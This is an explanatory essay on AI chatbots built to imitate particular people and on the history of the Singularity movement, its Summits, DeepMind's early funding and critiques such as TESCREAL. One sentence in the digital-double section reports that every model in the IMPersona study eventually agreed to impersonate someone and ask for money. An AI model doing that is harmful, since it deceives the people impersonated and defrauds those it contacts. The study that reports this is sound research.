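In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a program imitating that person, without being told which. The best program, a small model fine-tuned on the person's messages and able to look up memories from them, passed as the real person 44 percent of the time. The best model that relied on prompting passed 25 percent of the time, and the real people passed only 71 percent of the time. Asking about something current, such as the news or where the other party was at that moment, was the most reliable way to detect the program.

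A program may imitate human beings well but a particular person poorly. For *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a volunteer contributed about 72,000 private messages spanning ten years. Judges ranked the volunteer's own answers to 60 questions alongside answers from five imitation programs. Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer often ranked a program's answers above the real ones. Seven friends picked out the real answers more often than any program's. Fine-tuning helped more with everyday style, while retrieval helped more with opinions.

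In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a program to imitate the lead author, using 434,085 messages from about a decade of his conversations, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. In each ten-minute game, one of his friends acted as judge, chatting with two players and deciding which was really him. The judges picked the program in 7 out of 10 games against another friend who was pretending to be him. When the lead author himself played against the program, they picked him in 13 out of 20.

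Someone tossing a coin could easily get either result. In a separate experiment without AI, groups of people who knew each other well picked the real friend from an impostor in only 17 of 30 games. People are apparently not very good at recognising their friends from ten minutes of text, at least under these rules.

The rules made the game much harder for the judges. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and couldn't ask questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have made the game trivial. Even so, a shared past sometimes revealed which player was the program. One judge recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The program had received the same exchange but didn't use it.

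### The memory the diary omits

The forbidden birthday question resembles an example from Zanichelli and colleagues, in which a language model trained on a woman's diary most likely makes up any childhood memory she never wrote down.

They call the cause an information bottleneck. Suppose the diary never mentions the colour of her childhood kitchen, and everything in it fits a green, yellow, white or blue kitchen equally well. Four women, each with a different one of these kitchens, could have written the same diary. A model trained on it will answer the same way for all four, so on average it can't be right more than a quarter of the time. A larger model wouldn't do better, because the colour isn't in the data.

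Engineers can at least discourage these programs from making things up. Wellyanto and colleagues told theirs not to make up facts it couldn't verify, and it seldom did, although it once mentioned an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason. It gave vague answers instead, and some friends found it odd that they couldn't get a direct one. Unlike an emulation, such a program can't distinguish memories a person never wrote down from memories she never had.

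More words would narrow the gap, but probably not enough. The lead author's archive included about 169,000 messages he had sent. At eight words each, they come to about 8 megabytes of text. Kurzweil's estimate of everything one person knows, the smaller of his two figures for human memory, is 1.25 terabytes, over 150,000 times as much. A transcript of everything a person said in sixty years, at 16,000 words a day, would be about 2 gigabytes, roughly 1/600 of that estimate. Nor can anyone put all their skills into words, such as how to ride a bicycle.

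Kurzweil's plan to add DNA and other people's memories to his father's papers would help with some questions. DNA would give some information about his father's body and perhaps his temperament, but none about what happened to him. Other people's memories contain only what his father showed or told them. They also make the replica harder to check, because Kurzweil won't notice errors that come from his own recollections.

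### Whether behaviour could be enough

The gap is less discouraging than it looks, because a model has already learned much of what is in a person's head. She shares her language, her general knowledge and most of her habits with millions of others, so her words need to supply only what is different about her. Picking out one person from eight billion takes 33 yes-or-no answers, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. The Stanford results also suggest that a small part of an interview reveals the main differences. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

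But those 33 answers identify a person, and you can use them to look up other facts about her only if someone has already recorded those facts. The argument works for traits that go together, such as religion and views on marriage, because a model can infer one from the other. It fails for her kitchen, which has little to do with anything else about her. The dispute is therefore about how much about a person can be predicted from what else is known about her.

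Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, defends a version of the opposing view. He sets aside what goes on inside the copy and measures how well a particular judge, in a particular kind of test, can tell it from the original. If the judge chooses correctly a fraction *a* of the time, the copy's score is 1 − |2*a* − 1|, which is 1 when the judge can only guess and 0 when the judge is always right. The program that played against the lead author scores 0.70. The friends who impersonated each other in the games without AI score higher, at 0.87, even though they were still different people.

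A high score in a ten-minute game therefore doesn't mean much, and Brunet agrees that short tests are easier. He expects copies to have the most trouble with people who know the original intimately and talk to the copy over a long period. He suggests that the course of someone's own life is harder to copy than what she shares with other people of her type.

He also argues that a copy shouldn't have to do exactly what the person would have done, since she might have acted in several different ways. It should have the same range of likely responses, and change with experience as she would have. A program meant to stand in for someone for years would have to meet that standard, but one that answers routine email wouldn't, and a swindler could use an even less faithful copy. All the models that Shi and colleagues tested eventually agreed to pose as someone and ask for money.

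A useful experiment for anyone who hopes to survive as a digital double would test the double's memories. Researchers could ask volunteers several hundred questions about their past and withhold the answers. They would build a double of each volunteer from everything else she had written and said, and compare its answers with hers, with a close friend's guesses, and with those of a double made from someone else's archive. Adding her words in stages would show whether the double keeps improving until it recalls her past about as well as she does, or levels off at what a friend could guess.

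The evidence so far suggests that adding more of a person's words eventually stops improving the double, at least for style and opinions. In Guo's study, the imitation stopped improving after about eight years of messages, according to automatic measures of similarity. Peng's twins did about as well with a 13,000-character summary as with the full 128,000 characters. But none of these experiments measured private memories, and better methods might get more out of the same words, as the fine-tuned model at Stanford did.

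The experiment needs living volunteers to supply the right answers. Fredric Kurzweil is dead, so his family can judge the chatbot only by the papers he left and their memories of him.

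## The Singularity movement and how two claims came to be told as one

Kurzweil expects the Singularity and also hopes to talk to his late father again. Many of the people who spread the idea of the Singularity also had hopes for both the course of history and their own lives. The claim that the Singularity will be a point of no return and the claim that human minds could then be downloaded don't follow from each other, so the public came to hear them as one mostly because of who these people were and where they met.

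### Extropians and Singularitarians

The Extropians were a small group, many of them Californians, who wanted longer lives, greater intelligence and as little government as possible. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell started their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and an email list and an institute followed. The word "extropy" was chosen as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. On the list they discussed the Singularity, cryonics and uploading side by side. Moravec gave the keynote at their first conference in 1994, and More later ran Alcor, the cryonics organization.

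The Extropians treated uploading as something a person might do to improve herself, and the Singularity as a stage of history. Their FAQ defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. That is the middle of an S-curve like the one Theodore Modis drew. This definition doesn't require a machine more intelligent than a person or rule out going back.

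In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the Singularity. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher aged 20, used the word to mean an activist. His *Singularitarian Principles* described the Singularity as a secular event that was possible, desirable and worth working for. Kurzweil's 2005 book gave the word a third meaning, someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies "for his or her own life". Kurzweil was 57 that year, so a Singularity in 2045 raised the obvious question of whether he would live to see it.

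Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a year he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and the Institute turned to working out how to make one that was. By 2006 the Institute listed its fields as beneficial AI, the Singularity and global catastrophic risks, but not uploading.

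### Three meanings at one event

On 13 May 2006, Stanford University hosted a free, one-day Singularity Summit in a hall with about 1,800 seats. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted to an Extropian email list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, included two definitions of the Singularity. The organisers defined it as the "hypothesized creation of superintelligence", while Kurzweil defined it as a future period of very rapid change. An event listing, Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), defined it as a point past which present models of the future are no longer reliable.

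The release also listed a question for each of nine speakers to address. Kurzweil would ask whether the takeoff would be gradual or rapid and how people would stay in control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would ask whether superintelligence would reduce the risk of human extinction. None of the questions was about uploading. The closest came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who would ask how likely a network of "superminds" was to eclipse or absorb us.

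The sponsors included Kurzweil's website, a hedge fund belonging to PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and United Therapeutics, the drug company founded by Martine Rothblatt, who later wrote about "mindfiles". Yudkowsky's work helped draw Thiel in, according to an email from the Institute's director in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*.

At the next Summit, in September 2007, Yudkowsky tried to sort out the definitions by dividing Singularity thinking into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

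Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school of thought about the Singularity. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say roughly when a technology will arrive.

The event horizon school takes its ideas from Vinge. Its core claim is that minds more intelligent than ours will make a future that differs in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do.

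Yudkowsky puts himself and I. J. Good in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim extends Good's feedback loop from machines to any technology that makes minds more intelligent. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits. Economists and philosophers now express this condition as a product of returns greater than 1.

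Yudkowsky argues that the three schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. If someone forecasts the year 2099 by extending today's computing trend past the arrival of superhuman AI, the event horizon school must object that nobody can forecast that far, and the intelligence explosion school must object that progress will have left the old curve long before then. Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste".

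He treats Vinge's meaning as the original one because Vinge coined the word. But Ulam's 1958 recollection of von Neumann already combines acceleration with the end of human affairs as we know them, so the two ideas may have been joined before the separate schools of thought existed.

None of the three schools entails uploading. Accelerating change would lead to it only if brain scanning improved as fast as computing, and so far it has improved much more slowly. The intelligence explosion needs minds that can design better minds, and software can supply those without anyone copying a brain. Yudkowsky's example of people joining the self-improvement loop is a brain–computer interface, which leaves the brain in place.

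The event horizon school's view counts against the popular claim. If nobody can predict anything beyond the Singularity, nobody can predict that people will then be able to download their minds. The school's weaker core claim, that the future will be very strange, gives no more reason to expect downloading than to expect extinction.

### Who met at the Summits

The Summits ran every year from 2006 to 2012, first around San Francisco and then alternately there and in New York, and later ones drew over 800 people. The Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists about 150 talks and panels in *Singularity Summit*. Only six were mainly about emulating or uploading brains. An IBM researcher spoke on brain emulation in 2008. Chalmers, Anders Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene each gave a talk in 2009, followed by Dmitry Itskov, a Russian internet millionaire,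 in 2011 and the economist Robin Hanson in 2012. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* adds a 2010 debate on whether scientists would soon emulate biological systems realistically.

The other talks covered robot cars, the economics of growth, ageing, parrots and the history of violence. Speakers also stretched the meaning of "Singularity". The roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a period not an event", and others spoke about a "Social Singularity" and a "Metaverse Singularity".

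At the 2009 Summit, Chalmers said uploading would "suck" if the result was a zombie, a system that behaves like a person but has no experiences. He preferred gradual uploading, but offered some comfort to people who die before it is available. We lose consciousness every night, he said, and each waking is a little like the start of a new person. If that is good enough for ordinary survival, rebuilding someone from records of her brain should be good enough too. He called this the Buddhist view. A critic could answer that the brain that wakes is the same one that fell asleep, and that it stays active all night.

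The science writer Carl Zimmer attended that Summit for Playboy, sceptical of what he called a "techno-rapture". Afterwards he visited researchers working on technologies that Kurzweil regards as steps towards the Singularity. None took Kurzweil's extreme version seriously, and some thought it gave false hope to people with blindness or paralysis. But even the researchers' own forecasts, such as computers that people carry in their skulls for life, unsettled Zimmer.

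The August 2010 Summit had the largest practical consequence. Demis Hassabis, then 34, gave a talk on building artificial general intelligence, and his slides showed the name DeepMind in public for the first time. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the talk was a pretext for reaching Thiel. A year earlier, Thiel had told the Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long.

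DeepMind's founders met their first big investor, Thiel, through the Summit. millicosm's *Book Review* summarises a 2026 history by Sebastian Mallaby, in which Shane Legg brought Hassabis, whom he knew from University College London, to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction, but set the meeting at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, not at the Summit as people sometimes say. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had planned to use chess to get Thiel's attention, and found a chessboard in the living room. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that Hodson says the company raised.

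In his talk, Hassabis argued against copying the brain. He compared researchers trying to reproduce its physical networks to someone trying to understand Microsoft Excel by watching a computer's transistors. He proposed learning instead from the brain's general methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep. The most influential company to find backing through the Summits therefore started by rejecting the technical programme that uploading needs.

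Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who spoke in 2011 and 2012, also backed DeepMind. His investment fund joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, according to a comment, apparently his own, on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the young Thiel fellows on stage in 2012.

Elon Musk's route was less direct. Metz and colleagues report that he met Hassabis about two years after the 2010 party, at a conference that Thiel's investment fund organised, and then invested in DeepMind. Musk lost his say in DeepMind when Google bought it, and he helped start OpenAI in 2015.

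### Singularity University and the 2045 Initiative

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who runs prize competitions for new technology, launched Singularity University in 2009 on a NASA site in Silicon Valley. It taught entrepreneurs and executives how to use fast-improving technologies, from sensors to gene sequencing, on large problems. In practice it belonged to the accelerating change school, and it did not aim to achieve uploading. At the end of 2012 the university took over the Summits from Yudkowsky's Institute, which then dropped "Singularity" from its name.

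Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 with the central aim of moving minds into machines. Its schedule had four stages, called "avatars". By 2020 a person would control a humanoid robot by thought, and by 2025 surgeons would keep a brain alive inside an artificial body after the original body died. By 2035 engineers would transfer a personality into an artificial brain, and by 2045 people would have bodies like holograms. The first two deadlines have passed. Paralysed patients have moved cursors and robot arms through implants, but nobody has put a living human brain in a robot.

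Itskov's plan doesn't depend on a superintelligence or a runaway. He expected to succeed with money, laboratories and public support, so he accepted the claim about downloading minds almost without the claim about machines. But his final deadline was the year Kurzweil had predicted for the Singularity, and he invited Kurzweil to speak at his congress in New York in June 2013.

### How the press joined the claims

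In February 2011, Time ran Lev Grossman's profile of Kurzweil and the Summits as its cover story, under the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" and with a subtitle about "the moment when humans and machines merge". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called the cover the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far.

Grossman's article was more careful than its title. He wrote that nobody could predict what machines cleverer than people would do, and then listed some theories, each beginning with "maybe": that we would merge with them, that they would help us live longer, that we would scan our minds into computers, and that they would destroy us. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* cut the list to two outcomes and dated them to 2045, stating that "in that year" people would either merge with machines or scan their minds into computers.

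The last step in joining the two claims came with Itskov's congress. TheBlaze's *Google Futurist's Mind-Blowing Predictions About the Future of Technology* reported that people would be able to upload their entire brains by 2045, and added that "such an event is known as the 'singularity'". The Kurzweil remark it quoted, however, was about computing power. He said that by simulating the brain's functions, "we'll be able to expand the scope of our intelligence a billion-fold". Live Science ran its headline about mind uploading by 2045 after the same event.

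| | What happens in 2045 | When people can copy a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 book | A year's new computers add a billion times the intelligence of all humans in 2005 | By the end of the 2030s |
| Time's article, February 2011 | Machines have surpassed people | No date, and only a possibility |
| The Week | People merge with machines or scan their minds into computers | 2045 |
| TheBlaze, June 2013 | People upload their brains | 2045 |

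The reporters had some basis for the connection. TheBlaze also quotes Kurzweil as saying that the machine part of us will model the biological part so well that "even if that biological part went away it wouldn't make any difference", which amounts to gradual uploading. But the order of events in press accounts changed between 2005 and 2013. Kurzweil had expected mind copying some years before the Singularity, and the press came to present it as the Singularity itself. Immortality makes a better cover story than calculations per second, and readers who hoped to live forever would have remembered it better too.

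### A religion for engineers?

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci offers a deeper explanation of why the two claims were told as one. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, he compared Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. Those texts describe a world split between good and evil, believers who feel out of place in it, and a coming new world where the saved receive purified bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil's writing, the evil is the slow, forgetful, mortal body, the new world is one of pure computation, and uploading supplies the new bodies. Geraci also argued that such promises help researchers win prestige and money.

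If he is right, a story about machines taking over feels incomplete unless it gives the reader a place in the new world, which would explain why people kept adding uploading to a claim that doesn't need it. This fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, but not Good or Vinge. Good imagined a docile machine but didn't promise anyone a new body, and Vinge thought the human era would end with no guarantee that anyone would be saved.

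Novelists had made the comparison as a joke. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. Cory Doctorow, who spoke at the first Summit, and Charles Stross titled their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. The journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, made the comparison seriously. In 2009 he warned of "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he compares Yudkowsky's beliefs to those of a leading geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

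Yudkowsky had already complained in an essay that people who missed all three of the arguments had invented a fourth meaning of "Singularity". He called it "Apocalyptism", the idea that crazy nerds expect some unspecified huge thing. Kurzweil answers that his forecasts come from data on computing.

Their reply is sound as far as it goes, because an idea's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false. Epidemiologists who warned of a pandemic before 2020 were predicting a plague, as prophets have done for thousands of years, and they were right. They based their warnings on evidence about viruses and travel. The claims about the Singularity should likewise be judged on evidence about such things as returns to research and brain scans.

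The resemblance is still a reason to look for wishful thinking in the forecasts. In the 1990s Pattie Maes of MIT collected public predictions of when people would be able to download their minds. She found that the dates tended to fall around the forecaster's own seventieth birthday, early enough for the forecaster to benefit. Years later Stuart Armstrong, who had graded Kurzweil's forecasts, and Kaj Sotala looked for the same pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and didn't find it. Forecasters of every age tended to say 15 to 25 years. That doesn't point to fear of death, but it is still a bad sign, because a date that stays the same distance away carries little information.

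The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Maes's sample was small and informal, but the difference between their results is unsurprising. People who want to be downloaded need it to happen before they die. The machines' arrival has no such deadline, and many of the people who most expect it fear it.

### Gebru and Torres

In an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many companies treat general AI as a goal that needs no defence. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, lists them as transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want humanity to spread through space and merge with its technology. Rationalists are an online community that grew up around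 Yudkowsky's writing, effective altruists try to do the most good per dollar, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia that descends from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They think eugenicists' attitudes to race, class and disability survive in the movement to build general AI, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity there helps companies escape accountability. They also make the engineering argument that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

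The history of the Summits supports the part about people and money. Yudkowsky advertised the first Summit on an Extropian list, Max More and Bostrom spoke at it, and Thiel helped fund it, then funded DeepMind four years later. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also embraced the label, including "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023).

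But people who attended the same conferences didn't necessarily share a goal. The acronym covers both Andreessen, who wants AI companies to go faster, and Yudkowsky, who has spent years trying to stop them from building a superintelligence. The link to eugenics is stronger for some movements than for others. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leader of the British Eugenics Society, but we can infer little from that about a programmer who wants to train a better model. The goal of general AI is also older than the bundle. The researchers who named the field in 1955 already hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence, more than thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

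Gebru and Torres's argument is about motives and harms, so someone could accept all of it and still think that machines will surpass people. It bears more directly on the popular claim that minds could then be downloaded, because it raises the question of who would have access. Technology that depends on private money and expensive laboratories would probably reach the rich first, and Vinge worried about a sinister elite as early as 1993.

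### Who uses the word now

The best-known people using the word in 2025 and 2026 run AI companies. Altman and Musk have both declared that the Singularity has begun. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that he thinks in ten years' time people will recognise the foothills he speaks of (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). All three are talking about machines. Altman's essay also predicts that some people will choose to "plug in", but that means connecting a computer to a living brain rather than copying the brain.

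Researchers who study feedback in AI development tend to use Good's term, "intelligence explosion", instead. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes one driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs faster chip production as well. The glossary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, still describes "Singularity" as a term with several meanings and refers readers to Yudkowsky's three schools.

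People trying to emulate brains have largely separated from the Singularity movement. Eon Systems made its virtual fly without a superhuman machine, and Max Schons doesn't assume one in his dates for a human emulation. Kurzweil, now 78, is the main figure who still presents the Singularity and mind downloading as one story.
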